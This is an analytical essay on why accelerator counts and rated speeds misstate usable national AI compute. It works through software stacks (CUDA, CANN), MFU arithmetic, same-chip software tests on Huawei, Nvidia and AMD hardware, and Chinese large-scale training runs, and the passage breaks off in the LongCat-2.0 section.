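# Chip Counts, Software and Usable National AI Capability

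## What a chip count measures and what software adds

An accelerator is a computer chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known accelerators, its GPUs (graphics processing units), and the Chinese company Huawei sells a competing line called Ascend. Companies need thousands of these chips to build a large AI model and serve it to users, so analysts often judge a country's AI capability by its number of accelerators or the sum of their rated speeds. Both figures are fairly easy to get because chipmakers publish the ratings, and outsiders can estimate production from sales reports and factory capacity.

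A chip's rated speed, though, is what it could do if all its arithmetic circuits worked without pause. Real programs run well below that speed, and how far below depends a good deal on the compilers and libraries that turn a model into instructions for the chip, and on the engineers who tune that software. This matters most for China. US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips there, and many Chinese companies are moving to chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, whose software is years younger than Nvidia's. If Chinese accelerators are idle more of the time than American ones, a chip count overstates the computing power China can use. People often conflate two open questions: how large that overstatement is, and whether China would gain more from better software or from more chips.

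### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

Most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. In PyTorch, the open-source framework that most AI developers use, this takes one line of Python, `y = x @ w`. Suppose x and w each have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Each entry in the result takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, so the full calculation takes about 2 × 8,192³ operations, or roughly 1.1 trillion. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU that began shipping in 2022, is rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, it would finish the calculation in 1.1 milliseconds.

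PyTorch first checks the shape and number format of the tables and which device holds them, then looks up the code registered for matrix multiplication on that device. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes the work can take from there, in an account of Google's own accelerators, the TPUs. The software may call a ready-made kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, from the chipmaker's library. A good library holds many kernels for matrix multiplication alone, each tuned to certain sizes and formats. Alternatively, the software may pass the model, laid out as a graph of operations, to a compiler, which rearranges the graph, merges neighbouring steps so that intermediate results stay on the chip, and writes instructions for that exact generation of accelerator.

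The kernel then does the multiplication, and most of the difficulty is in moving data. The tables sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor. The kernel cuts them into tiles, copies a few at a time into a small, fast memory on the chip, and fetches the next tiles while the arithmetic units work on the current ones. Each of the three tables takes up 134 megabytes, and the H100's memory moves 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading x and w once and writing y once takes about 0.12 milliseconds, which a good kernel overlaps with the arithmetic. A kernel that fetched each input from HBM twenty times would produce the same answer, but the traffic alone would take 1.6 milliseconds and leave the chip idle much of the time.

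Large models do not fit on one chip, so developers split the tables. If eight chips each do an eighth of the multiplication, the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds. But in one common way of splitting, each chip produces a partial answer as large as the whole of y, and the chips have to exchange these answers and add them together. A communication library (Nvidia's is NCCL, Huawei's is HCCL) handles this step. Adding chips reduces the arithmetic each one does, but it does not reduce the exchange in the same way. A good library sends early pieces while later ones are still in progress and keeps the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Wongpanich and colleagues say that AI workloads tend to be limited more by communication than by computation, largely because big models are spread over so many chips.

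Faults in these layers cause different problems for users. If the framework has no code for an operation on that chip, the program stops with an error, or the operation runs on the CPU while the accelerator sits idle. If the library lacks a kernel for an unusual operation, someone has to write one, which may take a specialist days or weeks. A weak compiler produces code that gives correct answers but runs slowly. A slow communication library can leave thousands of chips waiting for one link, and an unstable one can crash the whole job.

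Software can have a large effect even where every layer exists. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites measurements on one type of Nvidia rack in which changing the serving software raised output per GPU nearly fivefold, from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (word fragments) per second.

### CUDA and CANN

Nvidia's version of these lower layers is CUDA, a programming platform with its own compilers, libraries and tools, which runs only on Nvidia chips. Nvidia released it in 2007, when GPUs were mainly for video games. The company gave the software away and relied on people already having gaming cards to run it. McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* recounts how Nvidia engineers also worked alongside scientists to move their algorithms to CUDA. By 2012 researchers had used CUDA to train AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model. Libraries such as cuDNN, for deep learning,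 followed. Developers still optimize new PyTorch features for CUDA first, and a standard PyTorch installation is configured for Nvidia GPUs.

Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which Epoch AI dates to 2018, eleven years after CUDA. Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore, which fills the same role as PyTorch, but its adapter, torch_npu, is more practical for developers because it lets them run ordinary PyTorch code on Ascend chips. In August 2025 the company announced that it would make CANN open source. In *Stack battles* (2026), the Brussels think tank Bruegel considers the adapter just as important as that move, since it lets developers switch from Nvidia's hardware while still using PyTorch, which they already know.

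The torch_npu adapter lives outside PyTorch's main code, so nobody automatically tests whether a change to PyTorch breaks it. A Huawei engineer acknowledged at a 2024 developers' meeting that devices supported this way often have stability problems. McMahon also quotes an intern who spent six months on the Ascend 910B, an earlier Huawei chip, and could rarely find fixes online; Huawei's own support engineers had to solve some of the bugs. Stories like this come from forums where people go to complain, and they describe the software of 2024 and early 2025, but they do show that debugging is harder when few other developers have met the same problems. With CUDA, a developer who hits an obscure error can usually find someone else who has had it.

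Some of the difficulty was in the chip itself. Earlier Ascends used an execution model that made efficient use of silicon but was hard to program and incompatible with code written for Nvidia GPUs. According to Epoch AI, Huawei gave up some chip area on its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, to support the execution model that CUDA is built on. "Software gap" is therefore a slightly loose term, since part of the remedy is new hardware.

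### Training and inference

How much the software matters also depends on the job. To train a model, the computer runs examples through it, measures the error, works backwards to see how each of the model's adjustable numbers (its weights) contributed, and changes the weights slightly. It repeats this for weeks on thousands of chips that must stay synchronized, so a single failure can halt all of them. Inference is the use of the finished model, and for a chatbot it has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which requires large multiplications like the one above. In decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token.

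When an H100 runs decode for one user, x shrinks from 8,192 rows to one. The arithmetic would take 0.14 microseconds at the rated speed, but reading w still takes 40 microseconds, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99 per cent of the time even with perfect software. Operators get around this by grouping many users' requests, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Huawei has designed its 2026 chips around the difference between prefill and decode. The Ascend 950PR, for prefill, has memory that moves 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT, for decode, has the same processor but memory that moves 4 terabytes per second.

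Training requires more from software than inference does: kernels for both the forward and backward passes, communication between chips that stays reliable for weeks, and a quick way to save progress and recover after a crash. Inference can start from a model that someone trained on Nvidia chips and exported in a portable format such as ONNX, though some operations do not export cleanly. For this reason, McMahon regards deployment as Huawei's most immediate opportunity. A report that a model is "running on Ascend" is therefore not evidence that anyone could have trained it there.

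### What the standard measures count

Peak throughput is the theoretical maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second in a stated number format. The format matters because a chip can often process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit, both marked with an asterisk meaning "with sparsity". Sparsity is a technique that skips zeros arranged in a regular pattern. Without it, the values are half as high, according to University of Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, so the usual figures for ordinary, "dense" matrices are 989 trillion and 1,979 trillion. Comparing one company's sparse figure with another's dense one introduces a factor-of-two error, even before accounting for software.

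Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak throughput divided by the H100's. Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit throughput. The Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so a 950DT counts as about half an H100. The older Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit throughput by the H100's, which is 989 trillion operations per second.

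US export rules use a related figure, total processing performance, which is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100, the 16-bit rating gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and the 8-bit rating gives the same result, 1,979 × 8. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from gaining or losing when its data sheet quotes a shorter format. If formats give different results, the highest counts. The inputs are theoretical maxima, which the rules take to be the highest values the manufacturer advertises.

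None of these figures accounts for software, so a chip would score the same with no working compiler as with an excellent one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on sales to China, kept total processing performance and added a limit on memory bandwidth, which is also a hardware rating. An interim rule of November 2026 extends the controls to remote access but, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), still relies on the existing hardware classification. Regulators have at times allowed for the difference between rated and actual performance. An older US measure for whole computers multiplied the peak performance of vector processors by 0.9, a weight based on the share of peak such machines reached in real use. The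 weight depended on the type of processor and took no account of whose software ran on it.

Epoch AI calls H100-equivalents an on-paper comparison and expects Huawei's realised performance to be lower than they suggest. The measure omits memory bandwidth as well as software. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the 4-bit throughput of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but only twice its memory bandwidth. Because decode depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the throughput ratio may understate how well the Huawei hardware suits that task.

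### From rated speed to usable compute

Usable compute is the model arithmetic that a set of chips actually completes. It can be written as a product:

**usable compute = number of chips × peak throughput × occupancy × productive time × MFU**

Occupancy is the share of installed chips, or of their hours, assigned to any work. Productive time is the share of a run's elapsed time that advances the work, excluding time lost to failures and restarts. If a job crashes three hours after it last saved its progress, those three hours do not count. MFU, or model FLOPs utilisation (a FLOP is one floating-point operation), is the share of peak throughput that goes into the model's own arithmetic while the run is advancing. Training a standard model takes about six operations per weight per token, so an outsider can work out MFU from a few published numbers. With invented figures, a model of 100 billion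 weights that processes 600,000 tokens per second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. On 1,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, its MFU is 36 per cent.

Google measures its fleet in nearly the same way. Wongpanich and colleagues multiply three fractions: the share of the fleet's time when jobs have all the chips they need, the share of that time that produces saved progress, and how close the program then comes to its ideal speed. Their first fraction is stricter than occupancy, because a job holding 999 of the 1,000 chips it needs counts as having none. Under the definitions here, those 999 chips are occupied and the wait is subtracted from productive time. Either division works as long as no loss is counted twice. Double counting is a risk with published MFU figures because some companies average over a whole run, including crashes.

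The numbers below are invented, and chosen to be round.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Peak throughput per chip (trillion operations per second) | 1,000 | 500 |
| Occupancy | 80% | 60% |
| Productive time | 90% | 80% |
| MFU | 40% | 30% |
| Total on paper (10¹⁸ operations per second) | 100 | 50 |
| Usable compute (10¹⁸ operations per second) | 28.8 | 7.2 |

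Countries A and B have the same number of chips, but A has twice B's peak throughput and four times its usable compute. The gap widens because B loses a larger share of its peak throughput than A, which itself loses more than 70 per cent. If both lost the same share, the ratio would stay at two to one, so comparing peak throughput is misleading only when the losses differ. A low MFU on Chinese chips is therefore hard to interpret without the MFU of comparable work on Nvidia chips.

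Software and engineers have no direct effect on the number of chips, which depends on factories, budgets and export licences. Peak throughput is also a property of the hardware, but if the 8-bit software is not ready and developers have to stay with 16-bit numbers, they can use at most half of the 8-bit rating. Occupancy depends partly on software. Chips can stand idle because customers find them too hard to program, but also because the building has no power or the owner has no customers. Productive time depends on how often the hardware breaks and on how fast the software saves and recovers. Software has its largest effect on MFU, though memory bandwidth, the network between chips and the shape of the model still limit it. In the invented example, B's lower productive time and MFU together account for a factor of 1.5 in its shortfall against A. Its lower occupancy accounts for another factor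 of 1.33, which may have nothing to do with software.

The factors also interact. When a better compiler shortens each step of a training run, fixed delays such as start-up take a larger share of the time, and Wongpanich and colleagues show that the gain disappears if the accelerator was waiting for data from its host computer. The product of the factors also doesn't account for time spent preparing the software. Porting is the work of changing software written for one kind of chip so that it runs correctly and fast on another. If porting takes six months, the model is six months late even if the resulting MFU is excellent.

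### Two claims about software

People who say that chip counts mislead may mean one of two things. The weak claim is that a fair comparison must discount chips with poorer software, because they deliver a smaller share of their rated speed. The strong claim is that software limits what a country can do more than the supply of chips does.

Tests that hold the chip fixed and change the software would support the weak claim, as would reports of MFU and productive time for similar models at similar scale on Chinese and Nvidia chips. A fivefold swing on a single type of rack leaves little doubt that there is some discount. It is less clear how large the discount is for Ascend chips and how quickly it shrinks.

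The strong claim needs much more evidence. It would gain support if working domestic chips sat unused because nobody could get models to run on them, or if buyers turned down chips that were cheap and in stock. Rising deliveries with no rise in completed training or in service to users would also support it. Queues for every chip Huawei can make would count against it. People also cite Chinese labs' preference for Nvidia hardware when they can get it, but this evidence is ambiguous because Nvidia's chips are both faster and easier to program.

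Simple arithmetic counts against the strong claim that software accounts for more of the gap in usable compute than hardware does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, on paper. For software to account for more of the gap than that, Huawei's Ascend chips would have to run at less than a twenty-fifth of the efficiency of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's chips reached 40 per cent of peak performance, for example, Ascend chips would have to run below 1.6 per cent. This comparison covers only two companies, and China also owns Nvidia chips and buys from other domestic makers, so it does not settle the question for the country.

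This arithmetic does not rule out a weaker version of the strong claim, that software could be the easiest limit to move even if it is not the one that reduces capability the most. New factories take years, while a team of good engineers might raise MFU by a third in months. Bruegel makes a separate argument, that the contest is shifting from the best chips to control of the full stack. That argument is about market power and who can lock developers in, and a country could win that contest while still short of compute.

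The two limits are also hard to separate over time because software matures through use. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's advantage to AI companies that push its chips to extremes and expose bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixes. A chip shortage gives Chinese labs a strong reason to tune their code for Ascend but leaves them fewer chips to tune it on.

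## Tests of the same chip with different software

Some tests change only the code that runs on a chip, so any rise in output comes from the software. Engineers have published such tests for Huawei, Nvidia and AMD chips, and twofold or threefold gains are common. It is harder to tell how much software handicaps China in particular, because Nvidia's chips also gain from better software.

### A training job on the Ascend 910C

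The most detailed test on a Chinese chip is the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). The institute's engineers post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, on Ascend 910C chips linked by Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system. Post-training is further training of a finished model, and in this test it updated every weight. An openly published recipe gave an MFU of 11.67 per cent. Tuning the software raised this to 34.22 per cent on the same kind of chip, so a thousand chips running the tuned software would do the work of 2,930 running the original recipe.

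The engineers began by measuring where the time went. They break a training step down as follows:

**step time = computation + communication not hidden behind computation + pipeline waiting + other idle time**

Communication took 52.2 per cent of the time the chips spent running kernels. Nearly half of that communication time went on combining results among chips that shared a layer or held copies of the same weights. Another 37 per cent of it went on passing data between groups of chips that held successive layers, and much of this was one group waiting for another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many expert sub-networks. Routing tokens to the experts took just 14.5 per cent of communication time, because the CloudMatrix links are fast.

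The time spent on computation was very uneven in quality.

| Operation | Share of computing time | Share of the operation's own run time with arithmetic units active |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, backward pass | 16.9% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | 12.8% | 52.5% |
| Matrix multiplication for the experts | 9.5% | 86.8% |
| Conversion between number formats | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Addition | 5.4% | 14.0% |

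Huawei's software evidently handles the experts' multiplications well, but it does worse on newer or smaller operations. Sparse attention, which has the model use only some of the earlier tokens, took about a quarter of all computing time, and its kernels spent most of that time determining which data to fetch and moving it. One training step also launched 206,503 kernels, many of them for tiny operations that read data from memory, changed it slightly and wrote it back.

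The engineers tried to reduce these losses in three ways, starting with how they divided the model among chips. Each device has only 64 gigabytes of memory, so a simple division has to spread each layer over perhaps four devices, which then keep exchanging results. The engineers spread the attention layers over two and kept each expert whole. They also gave each group of chips several smaller slices of the model, so that it spent less time waiting for its neighbours. They rejected DualPipeV, a schedule that suited another kind of cluster and hides expert traffic behind computation. Expert traffic already took little time on this system, and the schedule would have roughly doubled the memory needed for weights and gradients.

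The engineers then improved the coordination between the accelerators and their host CPUs. Training keeps running averages for every weight, and for a model this size they do not fit comfortably on the chips. The engineers stored the averages in the host's memory and fetched them in pieces, transferring one piece while the chip worked on another. This freed memory on the chips for larger batches and reduced the work they had to repeat.

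In the last step, the engineers merged chains of small operations in the kernels, and AuraKernel, an AI tool for rewriting kernels, made the backward pass of sparse attention up to 1.24 times faster.

Removing all communication time would have raised speed by a factor of 2.1 at most, so shorter computing or idle time must account for a good part of the rest of the 2.93-fold gain. The faster sparse-attention kernel saves only about 3 per cent of computing time, even though it speeds up the largest single item in the profile. Most of the kernel gains must therefore come from other changes, probably merging small operations.

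The 2.93 figure is still hard to use. The starting point was a public recipe for a model released only months before, and a lab with good engineers would not have stayed at 11.67 per cent for long. Some of the waste also came from the hardware, since more memory per device would have reduced the need to split the layers. Finally, the test compares Ascend with Ascend, so it can't be used to estimate a discount relative to Nvidia.

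### The same sensitivity on Nvidia chips

Serving tests on Nvidia hardware show how much software affects output per chip. Grouping more users' requests raises that output but makes each user wait longer, so a fair comparison holds the speed per user constant. Epoch AI's fivefold example did this when comparing two serving frameworks on a GB300 rack, which joins 72 Nvidia chips.

Several factors can contribute to a gap that size. A post by the PyTorch project compares April and June 2026 results for one framework, SGLang, serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300 chips. Output rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per chip at roughly 50 tokens per second per user. But only the June version used multi-token prediction, which drafts several tokens at once and then checks them. Without that technique in either version, the gain was 2.1-fold at 40 tokens per second per user. The April version's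 throughput also fell steeply above 40, which enlarges the gain measured at 50.

Some of the improvement came from mundane fixes. In one run, a one-line correction to the way SGLang scaled certain numbers raised the share of drafted tokens that passed the check from 57 to 70 per cent. Other changes let the software use shorter number formats. LMSYS's *Unlocking 25x Inference Performance with SGLang on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2026) claims that output per chip on the older GB200 rose by up to eight times in under four months. The newer version ran in a 4-bit format, so better code may not explain the whole gain there either.

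In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tracked how well several chips ran the model from the day of its release. They work at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that runs the open benchmark InferenceX. On Nvidia's B200, output per megawatt rose about 1.7 times in six weeks at a fixed speed per user. Power per chip stayed the same, so they attribute the whole gain to software. On the B300, a better kernel for the model's experts and a different way of splitting the model tripled output in less than a week.

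These gains are about as large as the one on Ascend. The comparison is loose because T-Rex was a training job and these are serving tests, but it suggests that a threefold improvement is common when a new model arrives, whatever the chip. T-Rex does not show that Ascend loses two-thirds of its potential while Nvidia loses none.

Nvidia's own software had faults too. Its serving engine, TensorRT-LLM, contained a kernel built for a layer width of 4,096, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a width of 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message instead of fixing the kernel, and the default settings produced corrupted output for more than a week. Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote the fix. Nvidia's users could easily avoid the problem by using the open-source frameworks vLLM and SGLang, which both ran the model properly on Nvidia chips from the first day.

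Better software can still improve the performance of even mature chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe TileRT, which compiles the whole decode stage into one continuously running program instead of launching thousands of kernels. On eight B200s, it produced 340 tokens per second for a single user with the model GLM-5. The fastest conventional result in the same 8-bit format was 113.6 tokens per second, on the newer B300. However, TileRT could serve only one request at a time, so it would be poorly suited to ordinary traffic. A conventional setup on GB300 produced about 50 per cent more tokens per chip while giving each user less than half the speed.

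Cheaper hardware shows a similar spread. Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark*, a company test of DeepSeek 4 on eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 cards, reports total output ranging from 122 tokens per second with one engine to 947 with another. The slowest engine left the cards 75 to 92 per cent idle. An intermediate setup kept them 88 to 97 per cent busy but produced only 653 tokens per second. Chips can be busy with avoidable work, so high activity on a monitoring screen is weak evidence of high usable compute.

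### Achieved against rated speed on a single chip

Tests of one operation on one chip remove most of these complications. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that SemiAnalysis measured the H100 at 700 to 750 trillion operations per second on large 16-bit matrix multiplications, or 71 to 76 per cent of the rated 989 trillion. This is close to a best case, since a real model contains many operations that suit the chip less well.

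The usual figure for the Ascend 910C is much less reliable. Blablová and Rahman give about 593 trillion operations per second, or roughly 80 per cent of the chip's rated 752 trillion, which would mean the 910C achieves a larger share of its rated speed than the H100 does. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying the H100's rated speed by 0.6 because DeepSeek had reportedly found the 910C to be 60 per cent as fast as an H100. If the 60 per cent applied to the speed an H100 actually achieves in matrix multiplication, the 910C would reach 420 to 450 trillion, or 56 to 60 per cent of its rating.

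The 80 per cent figure makes sense as a comparison of how much of its rated speed each chip achieves. On paper the 910C has 76 per cent of the H100's 16-bit speed. If it delivers 60 per cent in practice, the share of its rated speed that it achieves is about 80 per cent of the H100's share, which would be a software and efficiency discount of around 20 per cent.

Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference performance* reports a figure for inference, judging by its headline, and not for matrix multiplication. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* traces the figure to DeepSeek reports that have since disappeared, and notes that details are unavailable. It considers 60 per cent to be in line with the two chips' peak 16-bit speeds, which would mean that software caused no further loss. The H100 also supports FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format,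 at twice the speed. The 910C does not, so a 16-bit comparison overstates the 910C's relative performance on models that can run in FP8. The evidence for the 60 per cent figure is too weak to support a national estimate.

The T-Rex profile is better evidence about the 910C because engineers recorded it on working chips. The arithmetic units were active for 87 per cent of an expert multiplication, which suggests that Huawei's kernels can keep the chip busy on work that suits it. However, the profile doesn't convert this activity into achieved speed, which is a slightly different measure.

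In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) ran their own tests on one Ascend 950PR, a newer chip, to measure how long a core waits for data from memory. The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with 18 or fewer blocks of work in progress, 182 with 56 blocks, and 391 with 64, when some of the work apparently had to wait for a free core. These delays do not show what share of its rated arithmetic the chip achieves.

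An analyst who gives every Huawei 950 the top rating could overstate their combined performance, even before accounting for software. Huawei sorts both its processors and its memory into grades, and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT with different numbers of cores, though some may exist only for testing. The variant they tested had 28 cores for matrix multiplication.

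Other comparisons of Ascend with recent Nvidia chips also depend on modelled figures. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* calculates an estimate of the output of a fleet of Ascend chips, then lowers it to allow for the gap between its model and real systems. It compares the result with InferenceX's measurements of a GB300 rack, and warns that the rack had faster settings, shorter prompts and software written for Nvidia. A ratio of the two figures would reflect the difference between calculation and measurement as well as the difference between the chips.

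### AMD against Nvidia

AMD allows a comparison with Nvidia that is not available for Ascend. The American company's MI355X competes with Nvidia's B200, and outsiders can buy or rent both chips and run the same models on them. The MI355X has 1.5 times as much high-bandwidth memory as the B200 and a competitive rated speed, but its software platform, ROCm, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

The gap was widest when DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out. Shan and colleagues could get only one or two tokens per second per user from the MI355X, far slower than people read. AMD's own serving engine, ATOM, could handle only one request at a time. Many operations had no working AMD kernel and fell back on slow, general-purpose code. AMD's engineers replaced this code piece by piece, and throughput rose more than 100-fold within about a month. Part of the gain came from switching to the model's native 4-bit format,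 which had not worked at first.

The factor of 100 mostly reflects how badly the chip ran the model on the first day. An MI355X offered hardly any usable compute to a buyer who needed the model that week, but a month later it beat Nvidia's older H200 at some settings. The discount for immature software therefore depends heavily on when someone measures it.

AMD also had difficulty combining techniques. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that in February the MI355X was slightly ahead of the B200 at some settings when it ran prefill and decode on separate chips in an 8-bit format. When operators also spread the experts over many chips and switched to 4-bit numbers, the B200 won decisively. Each feature worked by itself on AMD's chips, but the large serving systems that companies run need all of them together.

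More recent tests show a smaller gap. In August 2026 Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, introduced a benchmark built on long tasks with many turns, of the kind that coding agents produce. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that the MI355X fell behind the B200 when operators pushed for high throughput, and blamed kernels that AMD still had to optimize. With another Chinese model, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison* gives these figures:

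| Speed per user (tokens per second) | B200 output per chip | MI355X output per chip | B200 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 8,517 | 7,270 | 17% |
| 151 | 6,578 | 4,916 | 34% |
| 203 | 4,221 | 4,223 | none |

AMD's chips sometimes outperform Nvidia's. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) puts the MI355X ahead on two of three models, by medians of 30 and 27 per cent. The B200 led by 17 per cent on the third, Kimi-K2.6, but lost that lead with long inputs and many users, when the MI355X's larger memory mattered more. Signal65 discloses that TensorWave, a cloud company that specializes in AMD hardware, supplied the AMD chips. This calls for some caution, though both chips ran comparable software on servers of the same size.

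For models that AMD's engineers have had time to work on, the remaining difference is often a few tens of per cent, in either direction. That is far smaller than the differences in rated speed and production between Huawei and Nvidia. Applying AMD's figures directly to Huawei would be optimistic, because AMD's engineers already take part in the frameworks and benchmarks used here. Still, AMD's experience makes a permanent five- or tenfold software discount look unlikely for any chip with a capable team behind it.

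### Other models and larger clusters

A good result on one model may not carry over to the next, even within one family. vLLM (2026) reports that GB300 chips processed prompts at 22,476 tokens per second per chip with DeepSeek-R1 but 7,360 with the later DeepSeek-V3.2, though the settings were not identical. When the chips also had to generate replies, the gap nearly closed, with 3,072 for R1 and 2,816 for V3.2. vLLM's developers still thought performance on the newer model had plenty of room to improve. A single "software efficiency" figure for the GB300 would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

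Nvidia's older chips also perform poorly when engineers stop tuning software for them. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, ran Kimi K3 poorly because nobody had written the specialized kernels it needed. Hopper had run DeepSeek-R1 well for years because engineers kept improving the software. On the same Kimi K3 test, an AMD system beat Nvidia's GB300 over part of the range. CUDA makes such kernels easier to write, but engineers still have to write them, so a country with few kernel engineers has to choose which models and chips they work on.

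The number of chips in a run is a separate problem. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, June 2026) reports a run on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, which was probably the T-Rex work or something close to it. Training a leading model from scratch takes tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI notes that communication takes up more of the time at that scale, and it already used half of the chips' kernel time in the T-Rex profile.

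Failures also become more frequent in larger clusters. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails once every five years. A cluster of 1,000 chips would have a failure about every 44 hours, and one of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes. If each failure stops the whole job and the software needs half an hour to recover, the small cluster loses about 1 per cent of its time and the large one loses more than a third, even if both have the same MFU between failures.

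## Reports from training runs and live services on Chinese chips

Huawei and Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, have each trained large models from scratch on thousands of Chinese chips, and DeepSeek now serves a substantial part of its traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950. The companies supplied nearly all of the figures themselves and had little reason to publish runs that went badly. Still, the training runs are evidence that every layer of the software can work together for weeks, which a test of one kernel or one small cluster can't show.

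### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei's Pangu Team describes the earlier run in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). The model is dense, meaning every token passes through all of its 135 billion weights. The team trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, and reports an MFU of more than 52 per cent. At six operations per weight per token, the training run required about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations.

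Much of the engineering went into keeping chips from waiting for each other. The team divided the model's layers into eight successive stages on different chips, so the chips that hold the last stage have nothing to do until the earlier ones pass on their results. If a batch of text goes through p stages in n pieces, the chips are idle for this share of the time:

**idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)**

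For most of the run, each batch contained 2,048 text sequences, divided among 128 copies of the model, so each copy processed 16. With each copy split into eight stages, the chips would have been idle 30 per cent of the time. The team then gave each chip six small slices of the model instead of one large one. This got work to the last chips sooner and cut the idle share to 6.8 per cent.

The same formula helps explain why big clusters are inefficient. If Huawei had doubled the number of chips without enlarging the batch, each copy would have had only eight pieces to process, and the idle share would have been 47 per cent with thick slices and 13 per cent with thin ones.

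Better scheduling raised MFU to about 43 per cent. Merging kernels and overlapping communication with multiplication then raised it to 52 per cent. The team calls the second gain a 9 per cent relative improvement, but it is nine percentage points, or a relative improvement of about a fifth. The team also reports no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error that can force engineers to return to an earlier saved version. This is good evidence that the arithmetic was stable, but it does not show how often chips or links broke.

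The same team's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights, about 39 billion of which are used for each token. On roughly 6,000 Ascend chips, the team reached 1.46 million tokens per second and an MFU of 30.0 per cent, up from 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 chips with an earlier version of the software. Recomputing or moving intermediate results more selectively, to save memory, raised MFU by 15.8 per cent. Hiding communication behind computation added another 11 per cent, and changes to the host CPUs, which had been handing out work too slowly, added 16 per cent. Merging kernels added only about 6 per cent.

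Huawei also fitted the model to the chip. The team simulated about 10,000 designs on the Ascend 910B and picked one of the fastest. Its widths are multiples of 256 because the chip's arithmetic unit multiplies 16-by-16 matrices and handles such sizes without waste. Among the finalists, a design with 61 layers trained nearly 15 per cent faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. A lab that adapts someone else's model to Ascend starts at a disadvantage, as the *SLAI T-Rex* engineers did with their 11.67 per cent.

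The usual counting rule gives an MFU of about half the published 30 per cent. At six operations per active weight per token, 1.46 million tokens per second is 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 57 trillion per chip. The 910B is rated at 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half the rating of the two-processor 910C, so the MFU would be about 15 per cent. The same calculation for the earlier software gives 9.5 per cent, also half the published figure, so a misprint is unlikely. Huawei probably counts arithmetic that the usual rule leaves out, such as the comparisons between tokens in attention. It may also divide by a lower peak, though that peak would have to be about 190 trillion to explain the whole gap. Analysts who compare this 30 per cent with an MFU calculated by the usual rule will overrate the Ascend run by a factor of two.

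At 1.46 million tokens per second, the cluster would need about 105 days to process a corpus as large as Pangu Ultra's, even without interruptions. MFU leaves out stoppages, so the 30 per cent figure would be the same however often the cluster stopped.

### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. The company claims it is China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware, according to Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*. It has 1.6 trillion weights and uses about 48 billion of them per token on average. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the model was trained on a cluster of more than 50,000 chips, using over 35 trillion tokens of data. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored above GPT-5.5 and below Claude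 Opus 4.8.

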